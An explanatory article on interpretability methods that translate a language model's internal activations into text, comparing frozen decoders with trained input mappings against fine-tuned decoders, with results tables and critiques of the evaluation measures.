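# Translating a language model's activations into words: frozen versus fine-tuned decoders

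## What it means to translate activations into words

Activation verbalisation is a family of techniques for turning a language model's internal numerical state into ordinary sentences. It is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Each technique uses two language models, or one model twice. The *target model* processes some text, researchers copy part of its internal state, and the *decoder* takes that part as input and writes a description of it. General methods of this kind appeared in early 2024. Some researchers keep the decoder's weights fixed and train at most a small function on its input, while others fine-tune the decoder for the task.

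Older tools give narrower answers than a decoder does. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal state, can only sort that state into classes chosen in advance, as *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) pointed out. Methods that project the state onto the model's vocabulary return a list of likely words. A decoder can produce any sentence, including one about something nobody thought to look for, but the sentence may have nothing to do with the state it received. Much of the later dispute comes from this problem.

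### Activations, features and labels

A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that many of these experiments use, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in this model, and each layer adds something to it. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, write layer $\ell$ as

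$$\hat h^{\ell} = \mathrm{MSA}^{\ell}(h^{\ell-1}) + h^{\ell-1}, \qquad h^{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\hat h^{\ell}) + \hat h^{\ell}.$$

MSA is attention, which brings in information from earlier token positions. MLP is a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Each plus sign adds the new output to the old vector, and this running sum is the *residual stream*. After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream into probabilities for the next token. An *activation* is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position.

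Because all layers add to the same vector, Chen and colleagues conjectured that vectors from different layers share roughly one format. If so, a vector from a late layer should still be usable at an early one. The untrained methods depend on this conjecture, which seems to hold only in part.

A single activation usually mixes many concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called an *SAE feature*. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues showed in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) that this works on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. A public collection for Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 features per layer, 32 times the number of entries in an activation vector.

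Features come without names, so researchers give each one a short text description, called a *label*. For example, "city names" is a good label for a direction that responds strongly to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" (Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, 2025). The usual labelling procedure is called auto-interp. Researchers run millions of tokens through the model, keep the passages on which the feature is strongest, and have a larger language model identify what those passages have in common (Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues, *Self-explaining SAE features*, 2024).

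The resulting labels vary in quality. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) describe a feature labeled "The assistant should complete a code snippet", a label it shares with 50 other features in the same collection. When a model wrote short texts to fit that label, the feature activated in 2% of them. Label quality matters because several groups use such labels both to train their decoders and to grade them.

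### One injection from start to finish

*Injection* means placing an activation inside the decoder's processing, at the position of a placeholder token. In the set-up of Pepper and colleagues, for example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct might receive the prompt "Tell me about the Riemann hypothesis." Before it starts to answer, they copy the activation at layer 19 from the last token position and subtract the average activation over about 50,000 prompts of the same form on other topics. The result is a direction that represents this topic more than the general process of starting an answer.

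We scale the vector to length one and multiply it by a number $s$, the injection strength. We then run the same model on a different prompt, `What is the meaning of "X"?`, where X is a placeholder, a reserved token with no meaning of its own. We also supply the start of the reply, `The meaning of "X" is "`, which ends with an opening quotation mark. At the embedding layer, where each token normally receives its starting vector, we replace the placeholder's vector with the scaled vector from the first run and leave all other tokens unchanged. The model then continues one token at a time until it closes the quotation mark.

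The second prompt does not contain the word "Riemann". If the continuation is about the zeros of the zeta function, the injected vector is the obvious source of that topic.

Other groups vary the details. Chen and colleagues inject at layer 3 and fill five placeholders with the same vector. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, inject several different activations at once, one per placeholder, and follow them with whatever question they like, such as whether a film review is positive. They also add the vector to the placeholder's own activation where others replace it:

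$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the placeholder's activation after the decoder's second layer and $v_i$ is the vector to inject. The formula rescales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$, so nobody has to choose a strength by hand. Karvonen and colleagues found that plain replacement made the activations grow too large during training.

### The untrained methods of 2024

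SelfIE and Patchscopes appeared within weeks of each other, and neither requires training a decoder. SelfIE, by Chen and colleagues, uses a chat model's ability to summarise a message on request. It puts an activation where the message would be and has LLaMA-2-70B-Chat continue from "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". Chen and colleagues tested it on TextWorld, a generator of text-adventure games. The target model reads a series of actions, the researchers take the activation at the last mention of an object, and the decoder has to choose between a true and a false statement about that object's condition. SelfIE got 60% to 80% right, depending on the layer, about as well as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. Guessing would get about half right, so the signal is real but fairly noisy.

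Ghandeharioun and colleagues built a general framework. A Patchscope consists of a prompt for the decoder, a position in that prompt, a mapping $f$, a decoder, and a layer at which to inject. The operation itself is one replacement,

$$\bar h^{\ell^*}_{i^*} \leftarrow f(h^{\ell}_{i}),$$

with the activation under study on the right and the decoder's activation on the left. (Their vocabulary can mislead: they call the model under study the "source" and the decoder the "target".) The mapping can be the identity, which leaves the vector alone, or a function that someone has trained. Several older methods turn out to be special cases. The logit lens, for instance, which turns a mid-layer activation directly into next-token probabilities, is a Patchscope with the identity mapping and the last layer as its point of injection.

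Different prompts extract different information from an activation. A prompt with examples of a token followed by an arrow and the same token again gets the decoder to name the token the activation represents. Another prompt asks for a description of an entity. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used it on the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers, and the decoder first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander. The method requires no training, yet it significantly outperformed trained probes on six of twelve tests of factual and commonsense knowledge and did about as well on five others.

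Both groups saw the same hazard. After injection the decoder still has most of its layers to run, and those layers can contribute knowledge of their own. So a correct description proves only that the information "can be decoded" from the activation with the help of that further computation, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues put it, and they say outright that the activation need not store all of it. Chen and colleagues give the case of a description that reads "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation may hold the whole thought, or it may hold only "Mount Everest", with the rest following from those two words as it would in any text. To separate the two they score each word of the description:

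$$\text{relevancy}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}).$$

$I$ is the decoder's prompt, $t_{<i}$ are the words it has already generated, and $h$ is the injected activation. A word that would have been just as likely without the injection scores near zero.

These methods were hard to use because the results depended on the injection strength. Kharlapenko and colleagues applied them to SAE features in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, and generated 32 descriptions of each feature at strengths from 0 to 200. At low strength, the descriptions of a single feature contradicted one another, perhaps because the signal was too weak for the decoder to pick up. At high strength, the decoder gave empty definitions that would fit almost any term, such as an expression "used to refer to something specific". The useful range between these extremes differed from feature to feature.

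One feature in Pepper and colleagues' test set, the one with the useless label about code snippets, actually responds to event listeners and callback functions, which are pieces of code that wait for something to happen. The untrained decoder described it as a small hill or mound of earth, perhaps a burial site, at strength 1, as a device that detects and reports an event at strength 2, and as a formal meeting at strength 3. Texts written to fit these descriptions activated the feature 0%, 17% and 3% of the time, respectively. Pepper and colleagues admit that they picked a striking case. But all three descriptions read like fluent dictionary definitions, and a user couldn't tell from the wording that the second was the closest to the truth.

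Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to find the right strength automatically. One measure compares the feature's direction with the decoder's internal state just before it starts to answer, but it keeps rising after the descriptions have turned generic. Another tracks how uncertain the decoder is about its first word. This uncertainty often dips near the best strength, but it is usually lowest at some other strength. Keeping the top three descriptions by a blend of the two measures brought agreement with the auto-interp labels to about 54%, against 51% for the full set of 32. Agreement was low partly because some of the labels were wrong. When the researchers checked 100 disagreements by hand, the untrained decoder alone was right in 33 and the label alone in 9. Under stricter marking, the decoder alone was right in 20 and the label alone in 21. The labels came from GPT-3.5, a weak labeller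 even then, so this is a modest result, but a user who reads the output at many strengths can learn something from an untrained decoder.

A likely reason for the narrow range is that the decoder has never received such an input. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) began with an exact copy of their target model, gave it mid-layer activations in place of a token embedding, and got nonsense. They attributed this to the copy never having received such an activation in that position. If this explanation is right, one can either reshape the vector until it resembles something the decoder handles well or train the decoder to handle the vector.

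### What each family of methods trains

Translation involves three parts: the target model, the input mapping that acts on the activation before injection, and the decoder. The target's weights stay fixed while the other parts train. Pepper and colleagues' objection that fine-tuning alters the model under study is therefore not quite right for the main examples. Belinda Li and colleagues state that they hold the target fixed and train only the explainer, and Karvonen and colleagues collect their training activations from the model as it was before fine-tuning. However, fine-tuning does mean that the model describing the activation is no longer identical to the one that produced it.

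The input mapping can be very small. Pepper and colleagues get most of their improvement from $f(h) = \alpha h + b$, where $\alpha$ is a single number and $b$ is a vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, this mapping has 4,097 trainable values.

Researchers train the decoder itself either by adjusting all its weights or by using low-rank adaptation. *LoRA* (2021) introduced this technique, which keeps each large weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have rank 4, training adjusts about 33,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the technique cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

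LoRA leaves $W$ unchanged, so some papers describe a decoder with LoRA as having a frozen backbone. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) does so, although it trains both a mapping and LoRA matrices inside the decoder. Such a decoder no longer computes what the target computes, so it counts as fine-tuned. Strictly, a *frozen decoder* has the target's weights and nothing added.

| Method | Input mapping | Decoder |
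|---|---|---|
| Untrained injection (Chen and colleagues; Ghandeharioun and colleagues) | None, or a strength set by hand; a trained mapping only between different models | Untouched |
| Trained input mapping (Pepper and colleagues) | Trained | Untouched |
| Fine-tuning on feature labels and other explanations (Belinda Li and colleagues) | Trained projection if the two models' vectors differ in size | Trained, in full or with LoRA |
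| Activation oracle, fine-tuned on questions and answers (Karvonen and colleagues) | Fixed rule that matches lengths | Trained with LoRA |
| Natural language autoencoder, fine-tuned by reconstruction (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Fixed scaling factor | Trained, along with a second model that rebuilds the activation from the text |
| Mapping and decoder together (*Faithful Activation Verbalization*) | Trained; turns one activation into several input vectors | Trained with LoRA |

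The decoder does not have to be derived from the target model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one decoder for the activations of several model families.

### Three meanings of "privileged"

Writers on both sides appeal to something "privileged" about a model reading itself, and they mean different things by it.

Pepper and colleagues say that a frozen decoder preserves privileged access "maximally" because interpreter and subject are the same network, and that each step of fine-tuning makes them less alike. Privileged access in this sense is a property of the set-up, so one can establish it by comparing weights, without reading any descriptions.

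Belinda Li and colleagues' *privileged access* hypothesis holds that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists it among the core hypotheses of interpretability. Testing it requires training at least two decoders on the same task and scoring each one. In a later essay, *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li sets a stricter standard by requiring that the other model have equal resources for training and use, as well as access to the first model's inputs and outputs. Otherwise the first model could do better merely by rerunning itself and observing what it does.

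The third usage concerns content. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information privileged if one can get it by inspecting a model's internal state but not from outside, for example by prompting. Their basic check is to ask a model the decoder's question, giving it the input text but no activations. If that model does equally well, the decoder's description has not been shown to contain privileged information.

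None of these guarantees the others. The untrained decoder in Millicent Li and colleagues' experiments is identical to its target, so it has all the privilege that Pepper and colleagues require. With Llama 3, it averaged 38% on questions such as which currency a country uses, while the same model averaged 64% from the text alone. Belinda Li and colleagues report an advantage for self-explanation, but they fine-tuned their decoders and concede in a footnote that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. A model could also be the best decoder of its own activations and still recover only information that was already in the input text.

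Karvonen and colleagues report the opposite case. Their activation oracle recovers secret words that a target model has learned to hint at but never state, and that don't appear in the prompt. The oracle and the target were fine-tuned separately from the same chat model, and the oracle never trained on the target's activations.

Using the same model as decoder and target can make it harder to show that a description holds privileged information. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges this problem for its own decoder, which starts from the same base model as the target and so shares its prior knowledge. Suppose the activation contains only a person's name, and the question is which country that person comes from. A decoder with the target's weights will answer from its own memory, giving the same country the target would have given, and the answer will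 look the same as if it had come from the activation.

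## The case for a frozen decoder with a trained input mapping

If an untrained decoder fails because it has never received such a vector in place of a word, the easiest fix is to change the vector. Pepper and colleagues did this in a paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Most of the training data already existed, because interpretability researchers have labelled tens of thousands of SAE features. Researchers usually treat these labels as the end product, but Pepper and colleagues use them as training examples, with each feature's vector as the input and its label as the correct output.

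### Training on labelled vectors

Pepper and colleagues used three collections. The first, from the company Goodfire, has 45,418 labelled features for layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 61,521 for layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The second, Llama Scope, is public and covers all 32 layers of the 8B model. They built the third themselves from 49,637 Wikipedia topics, computing a vector for each as in the Riemann example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote between 6 and 20 descriptions per topic, each of which had to identify that topic alone. "Heinrich Heine" was acceptable, but "German poet and writer of the 19th century" was not. The descriptions cost about $300. This method needs no sparse autoencoder, so anyone can repeat it on a model with open weights.

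In one training step, they scale the vector $h$ to length one and inject $f(h)$ at the embedding layer, with the prompt about the meaning of "X" that they took over from Kharlapenko and colleagues. They then supply the correct label $y$ as the decoder's reply and measure how improbable the decoder finds it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P\big(y_t \mid \text{prompt}, f(h), y_{<t}\big).$$

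$T$ is the number of tokens in the label. This is cross-entropy, the loss used in ordinary language-model training. Training backpropagates the error through all the frozen layers but updates only the mapping. Each label ends with a closing quotation mark and an end-of-turn marker, so that the trained mapping makes the decoder give one description and stop.

The decoder generates no text of its own during training, which reduces the compute needed. Training a mapping takes 4 to 6 hours on one A100 GPU for a model with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and 9 to 15 hours on three A100s for a 70-billion-parameter model.

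### How small the mapping can be

The simplest mapping, $f(h) = \alpha h$, works like untrained injection, except that it learns a single strength $\alpha$ for all vectors. Adding a *bias*, a constant vector $b$, gives $f(h) = \alpha h + b$. A further term $UV^\top h$, where $U$ and $V$ are matrices with only $r$ columns, lets the mapping treat up to $r$ directions differently from the rest. The most flexible version, the *full-rank* mapping $f(h) = Wh + b$, uses a full matrix $W$ and can transform every direction differently. Pepper and colleagues trained all of these on Llama-3.1-8B and measured the loss on pairs held out from training.

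| Mapping | Trained numbers | Loss, SAE features | Loss, topic vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ (identity) | 0 | 4.83 | 3.86 |
| $\alpha h$ | 1 | 4.54 | 3.52 |
| $\alpha h + b$ | 4,097 | 1.79 | 1.37 |
| $\alpha h + UV^\top h + b$, rank 16 | 135,000 | 1.64 | 1.25 |
| $\alpha h + UV^\top h + b$, rank 64 | 528,000 | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| $UV^\top h + b$, rank 64 | 528,000 | 1.65 | 1.25 |
| $Wh + b$ | 16.8 million | 1.74 | 1.16 |

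Assuming natural logarithms, a loss of 4.83 means that the decoder gave each correct label token a probability of about 0.8%, as a geometric mean. The learned strength raises this to 1.1%, the bias to 17%, and the rank-64 term to 20%. The bias therefore accounts for

$$\frac{4.543 - 1.787}{4.834 - 1.619} = \frac{2.756}{3.215} \approx 0.86$$

of the total gain on SAE features, which Pepper and colleagues give as about 85%. The same sum comes to 80% for the topic vectors and to 96% for a set of 131,000 features in Google's Gemma-2-9B.

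This result is odd because the bias $b$ is the same for every vector, so it can't indicate which feature the decoder has received. It can still help by making the decoder write text that reads like a label, and by bringing the injected vector into a range where the decoder responds to differences between vectors. Pepper and colleagues compare their method to soft prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and optimises an artificial input token in place of a prompt written in words. On that view, the bias acts like an instruction such as "write a short feature label".

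Injecting a vector of zeros tests this directly, since $f(0) = b$. With the mapping from Llama Scope, the decoder then writes "references to specific locations and their characteristics". With the mapping from Goodfire's features, it writes "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives". Both would pass for feature labels, even though the input contains nothing to describe. With the mapping from Wikipedia topics, the decoder writes "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin", which specifically identifies Tchaikovsky.

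In a second test, Pepper and colleagues converted all of Goodfire's labels to capitals and trained a new mapping on them. They then multiplied the input vector $h$ by a strength $s$, so that the decoder received $\alpha s h + b$. At $s = 0.5$, where the bias $b$ dominates, all the descriptions were in capitals. The share in capitals fell to 80% at 2.1, 17% at 3.4 and 1.4% at 5.5. Accuracy was highest at intermediate strengths. For the feature that responds to event listeners and callbacks, the decoder wrote "THE ASSISTANT IS EXPLAINING HOW TO USE A NEW CONCEPT OR FEATURE" at the lowest strength and "EVENT HANDLING AND CALLBACKS IN PROGRAMMING" at 1.3 and 2.1. At the highest strength, it wrote that the term means "on" or "at" and is a preposition. So the bias supplies the format and a default guess, the vector supplies the subject, and the strength sets the balance between them.

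The 85% is therefore a share of the loss, and it is weak evidence of how much training contributes to a description's content. A decoder that matched the style of the labels perfectly would improve a lot on this measure even if it described the wrong things.

### Why the largest mapping fails on features

On SAE features, the full-rank mapping memorised its training pairs, reaching a loss of 0.64 on them but 1.74 on new ones. On topic vectors, the same mapping outperformed all the others. Pepper and colleagues considered whether this was because each topic has about 17 descriptions while each feature has one, or because the topic vectors occupy fewer dimensions.

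The number of labels does not seem to explain why the full-rank mapping overfits on Goodfire features but not on topics. The mapping kept improving on new topics throughout training, even with only one label per topic. When each feature was given five extra paraphrases of its label, the mapping still overfitted, and its loss on new features began to rise about a third of the way through the first pass over the data. The remaining explanation is dimension, since more than 90% of the variation among topic vectors lies in about 200 directions, while the feature vectors spread over nearly all 4,096.

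The difference matters because $W$ only has an effect along directions in which the inputs vary. With 200 such directions, $W$ has roughly $200 \times 4{,}096 \approx 820{,}000$ effective parameters instead of 16.8 million. With features, all 16.8 million have an effect, and there are only tens of thousands of vectors to fit, many of them nearly orthogonal to one another. The mapping can then send each training vector more or less wherever its label requires, which makes it a lookup table. Pepper and colleagues describe this account as a conjecture, but the two controls fit it well.

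The $\alpha h$ term also improves the mapping. Without it, the rank-4 mapping $UV^\top h + b$ reduces 4,096 dimensions to four, discarding any differences between features that lie outside those four, and its loss is 2.00. Adding $\alpha h$ keeps every direction and lowers the loss to 1.69 with only one more parameter.

### Two tests of a description

Loss measures how closely the decoder's output matches a label, but the label may be poor. SAE features allow a better check because we can run the autoencoder on any text and see whether the feature is active. In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described two ways to use this check.

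*Detection scoring* gives a language model the description and a mixture of passages, some of which activate the feature, and has the model pick them out. The usual summary is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of picked passages that do activate the feature) with recall $R$ (the share of activating passages that the model picked):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

In *generation scoring*, a language model writes new texts to fit the description. The score, called the hit rate, is the share of those texts that activate the feature.

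Each test can miss flaws in a description. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". In detection scoring, the description "the word stop" may score well because randomly drawn passages rarely contain "stop" without one of those words before it. In generation scoring, the writing model may produce only sentences with "don't stop", leaving the feature's response to "won't stop" untested.

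Pepper and colleagues rely mainly on generation scoring, because it needs only the vector and no stock of passages. The model under study writes very short conversations to fit the description, and a conversation counts as a hit if the feature is active anywhere in it, however weakly. (They leave out the start-of-text token, which sets off many features for no good reason.)

A trained mapping still depends somewhat on injection strength, so the researchers generate one description at each of six strengths and keep the best. Picking the best of six noisy scores inflates the result even when all six descriptions are identical. In the final version, they therefore choose a description in one round of scoring and report its score from a second, independent round. As expected, this correction had the largest effect on the training labels, because each label was entered six times. Their score fell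 from 54.8% in the February 2026 preprint to 50.0%. The abstract's comparison of 71% with 63% also predates the correction.

### Better than the labels it learned from

On features of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that the mapping had not seen in training, the corrected results are as follows.

| Source of the six candidate descriptions | Hit rate | Detection F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained mapping with low-rank term | 69.7% | 0.747 |
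| Trained mapping $\alpha h + b$ | 66.8% | 0.760 |
| Training label plus five paraphrases | 60.4% | 0.701 |
| Training label, six copies | 50.0% | 0.673 |
| Untrained injection | 48.1% | 0.538 |

The decoder's descriptions outperform the labels that trained the mapping. A single mapping is fitted to thousands of labels, so errors in individual labels partly cancel, just as a straight line fitted to noisy measurements can be closer to the truth than most of the points. For 30 of 4,541 held-out Goodfire features in the 8B model, no wording of the training label produced a single hit in ten attempts, while a description from the decoder produced ten out of ten. The same was true of 87 of 3,243 features in Llama Scope.

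The fair margin is about 9 points rather than 20, because six different wordings of the same label already gain 10 points over six copies of it. The test may also be biased in the method's favour, since the 70B model writes both the descriptions and the texts that test them, and it may be good at acting on its own phrasing.

With six strengths to choose from, the untrained decoder's hit rate of 48.1% nearly matches that of the training labels, even though its loss on those labels is presumably very high, as it was in the 8B model. Much of the content was therefore available without training. The trained mapping adds about 20 points and makes the right strength much easier to find. On the project's web page, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) report that for Llama Scope the trained mapping yields a usable description at all six strengths for about 900 of 3,243 features, compared with about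 290 without training. For roughly 1,000 features, the trained mapping yields no usable description at any strength. "Usable" means only that one text in ten activated the feature, so the claim in their summary for lay readers that the add-on "fixes" invented explanations is too strong.

The lead over the labels disappears outside the Llama family. On Gemma-2-9B, the mapping $\alpha h + b$ reached 38.9%, level with paraphrased labels at 39.1% and well above untrained injection at 28.5%. The rank-64 mapping had the lowest loss of any mapping on those features but reached only 32.8%. A lower loss therefore does not necessarily mean a better description, and Pepper and colleagues suggest that future work should optimise description quality directly.

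For each column of the table, Pepper and colleagues pick whichever of the six descriptions does best on that test, and the two picks for a feature often differ. In one of the most extreme cases, the description "Technical and historical explanations of software and technology" scored 0.86 on detection and zero on generation, while "Windows operating system release history and timeline" scored zero on detection and 100% on generation. They suggest that a typical feature has core concepts that activate it strongly and peripheral concepts that do so less reliably. A broad description covers both and helps a judge sort passages, but someone who writes a text from it will usually miss the core. In these extreme cases, the broad descriptions tend to come from low strengths, where the bias dominates, and the narrow ones from high strengths.

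Pepper and colleagues regard the range of descriptions as an advantage, since users can choose the one that suits their purpose. This works for SAE features because users can score the candidates with the autoencoder. An ordinary activation has no such scorer, so users have no way to rank its six descriptions.

### Topics, transfer and scale

For topic vectors, the test is retrieval. An embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts lie close together, compares the decoder's description with entries for all roughly 50,000 topics. *Recall@1* is the share of descriptions whose nearest entry is the right topic, and recall@100 is the share with the right topic among the nearest hundred. With the full-rank mapping, recall@1 on new topics was 82.9%, compared with 0.04% for untrained injection. The headline figure is 93.7%, but 82.9% is the fairer measure because the higher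 figure takes the best of six strengths by looking up the correct topic, which a user could not do.

The descriptions do more than copy the prompt's wording. Pepper and colleagues gave the target the request "Tell me about propagating gradients back through a neural network", and all five descriptions they sampled were about backpropagation or automatic differentiation, terms not in the request. However, a description can pass the retrieval test even if it gets facts wrong. One example on the project page reads "Chuuk Lagoon, the site of the largest naval battle in history". The retrieval system would match this to Chuuk Lagoon, although the lagoon is known for an American air raid in 1944 and the largest naval battle is usually said to be Leyte Gulf.

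How well a mapping transfers to other kinds of data is less clear than the abstract suggests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the preprint reports that $\alpha h + b$, trained only on Wikipedia topics, reached hit rates of 41% and 50% on the two sets of SAE features, compared with 23% and 35% for the full-rank mapping. This supports the claim that simple mappings transfer better. On Gemma, however, $\alpha h + b$ reached 17.1%, the full-rank mapping 16.5%, and the rank-64 mapping, which did best, 26.1%. All of them did worse than untrained injection, which reached 28.5%. When trained on features and tested on topics, no mapping on Gemma exceeded 3.2% recall@1.

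The tiny mapping $\alpha h + b$ isn't always enough, even on data like its training data. On topics in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, its recall@1 was 8.3%, compared with 52.6% for the full-rank mapping. "A single bias vector suffices" is therefore a fair summary for labelling features in Llama, but not for naming topics in Qwen.

Transfer across layers worked much better. A single mapping $\alpha h + b$, trained on Llama Scope features from all 32 layers without any input indicating which layer a vector came from, reached a hit rate of 65.7%. Thirty-two separate mappings, one per layer, averaged 64.7%. Both figures come from a scoring procedure that takes less compute and tends to give higher rates. The result fits the conjecture that all layers share roughly one format, but it could also arise if the bias acts mostly as a general instruction that doesn't depend on the layer. Pepper and colleagues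 mention both possibilities.

They also expected larger models to interpret their own activations better, and had to separate this ability from larger models' broader knowledge. So they added a test based on the party game Taboo, in which the model describes each topic in plain text without naming it. The same retrieval system scores these descriptions to measure how well the model can convey a topic without having to decode it from a vector. The project page gives recall@100 for four sizes of Qwen-2.5.

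| Model size | From the activation | Taboo description | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 74.4% | 93.4% | 19.0 |
| 14B | 77.2% | 97.6% | 20.4 |
| 32B | 81.4% | 97.6% | 16.2 |
| 72B | 84.8% | 97.7% | 13.0 |

From 14B upwards, the Taboo score stays flat while the reading of activations keeps improving, so general knowledge can't fully explain the improvement. Larger models also tend to have longer vectors and therefore larger mappings, but the 14B and 32B models have vectors of the same length, and recall still rises by 4 points between them. This evidence is decent, but I have two reservations. On each model's single best layer, recall@1 is lower for the 32B model (32.3%) than for the 14B model (39.9%). The Taboo score is also only a loose ceiling, because Taboo descriptions must avoid the topic's name, which descriptions of activations may use.

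### Reading an intermediate step

By construction, each of these vectors represents one feature or topic. A method for interpreting a model's activations must also work on ordinary ones, which mix many things. Pepper and colleagues tested this on two-hop questions, in which the answer depends on an intermediate fact. For example, the answer to "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" is Athens, and the intermediate step, or *bridge entity*, is Plato. The model answers without writing out any reasoning, and "Plato" appears in neither the question nor the answer.

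They started from TwoHopFact, a public set of such questions, and kept those where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could name the bridge entity when asked for it and also give the final answer immediately. This left 5,546 questions (12% of the set), from which they sampled 500. For each question, they took the activation at every layer and token, injected it through a mapping $\alpha h + b$ trained on Wikipedia topics, and generated ten descriptions. A question counted as a success if any description contained any name of the bridge entity.

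The trained mapping succeeded on 455 of the 500 questions (91.0%), and untrained injection on 282 (56.4%). Only two questions were answered correctly by untrained injection but not by the trained mapping. Pepper and colleagues also trained linear probes, one per layer, to match activations to entities from a fixed list. Together, the probes found 85.6% of the entities. At the best single layer, the decoder found 73.0% and the best probe 67.0%. So the decoder does slightly better than probes, which are a good conventional tool, and it doesn't need the list.

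The success criterion is very lenient. With 32 layers, about 20 positions and ten descriptions at each, every question gets some 6,400 descriptions, and one mention among them is enough. If each description had an independent chance $p$ of naming the entity, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^{6400},$$

which is already 47% for $p = 1/10{,}000$. The untrained decoder's 56.4% may therefore reflect a very faint signal. A more telling figure is the share of single descriptions that name the entity. Where both methods succeeded, this was 4.26% with the trained mapping and 0.38% without. Eleven times as many is a real improvement, but it also means that more than 95 descriptions in 100 do not mention the entity, and somebody who doesn't know the answer has to find it among them.

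The average includes tokens before the model could have worked out the entity, so the rate is higher than 4% in some places. In the example on the project page, the question is where the author of *Twenty Love Poems and a Song of Despair* was born. At the formatting marker just before the model's turn, all ten descriptions name Pablo Neruda at every layer from 14 to 26. With the untrained decoder, no more than three in ten name him at any layer or token. If other questions are like this one, a user could look for names that recur across neighbouring layers instead of reading every description.

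Training data made a large difference here as well. A mapping trained on SAE features found the bridge entity for only 66.4% of the questions, and many of its descriptions named the token at which the researchers had taken the activation. Many SAE features represent single tokens, so this mapping had learned to bring out the token, while the mapping trained on topic vectors had learned to bring out the subject instead.

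Even when the decoder clearly outputs "Pablo Neruda", we can't tell whether the target had computed the name or the decoder inferred it from a trace of the title. Fine-tuned decoders have the same problem. The test does show that a mapping trained only on clean vectors remains useful on mixed ones, which Pepper and colleagues found somewhat surprising.

### What identical weights guarantee

These scores alone don't justify freezing, because a small LoRA decoder that Pepper and colleagues trained for comparison performed about as well. Their main reason for freezing is that it keeps the decoder identical to the model whose activations it reads. Any special ability the model has to interpret its own internal states would come from its weights, so any change to them might damage that ability. The argument doesn't require proof that the ability exists, since freezing is a cautious choice meant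 for, in their words, "preserving whatever privileged access exists".

Pepper and colleagues also argue in their introduction that fine-tuning "modifies the very model being interpreted", so an explanation might reflect the fine-tuning and not the original model. This objection does not apply to the leading fine-tuned methods, which keep the target model fixed. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, states that the target is a frozen copy of the original model, so training the decoder does not change the activations. Pepper and colleagues describe these methods accurately in their related-work section, where they say that the methods change the weights of the *explainer*.

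The corrected charge is weaker but still serious, because a changed reader can bring in content of its own. A fine-tuned decoder has millions of adjustable numbers in which to store associations such as "vectors of this sort usually go with answers of that sort", and it can then produce the usual answer whether or not the particular vector supports it. The mapping $\alpha h + b$ has nowhere to put them. For any two vectors,

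$$f(h_1) - f(h_2) = \alpha\,(h_1 - h_2),$$

so the decoder receives the original difference between them, rescaled and otherwise untouched. If it describes them differently, the cause lies in the vectors or in weights that training never altered. This is probably the best argument for the frozen camp, and unlike the appeal to privileged access it doesn't depend on an unproven ability.

But it covers only the smallest mapping. The topic-retrieval results come from a full-rank mapping with 16.8 million trained parameters, and on SAE features that mapping behaved like a lookup table even though the decoder was frozen. A decoder with a small mapping can also invent content, as the zero vector and *Eugene Onegin* examples show. Pepper and colleagues concede that both frozen and fine-tuned decoders can learn to produce plausible descriptions with no basis in the activation.

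They also point out that when the target improves, the reader does too, since the two are the same model. But fine-tuning a copy of the target has the same benefit, and both Karvonen and colleagues and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this.

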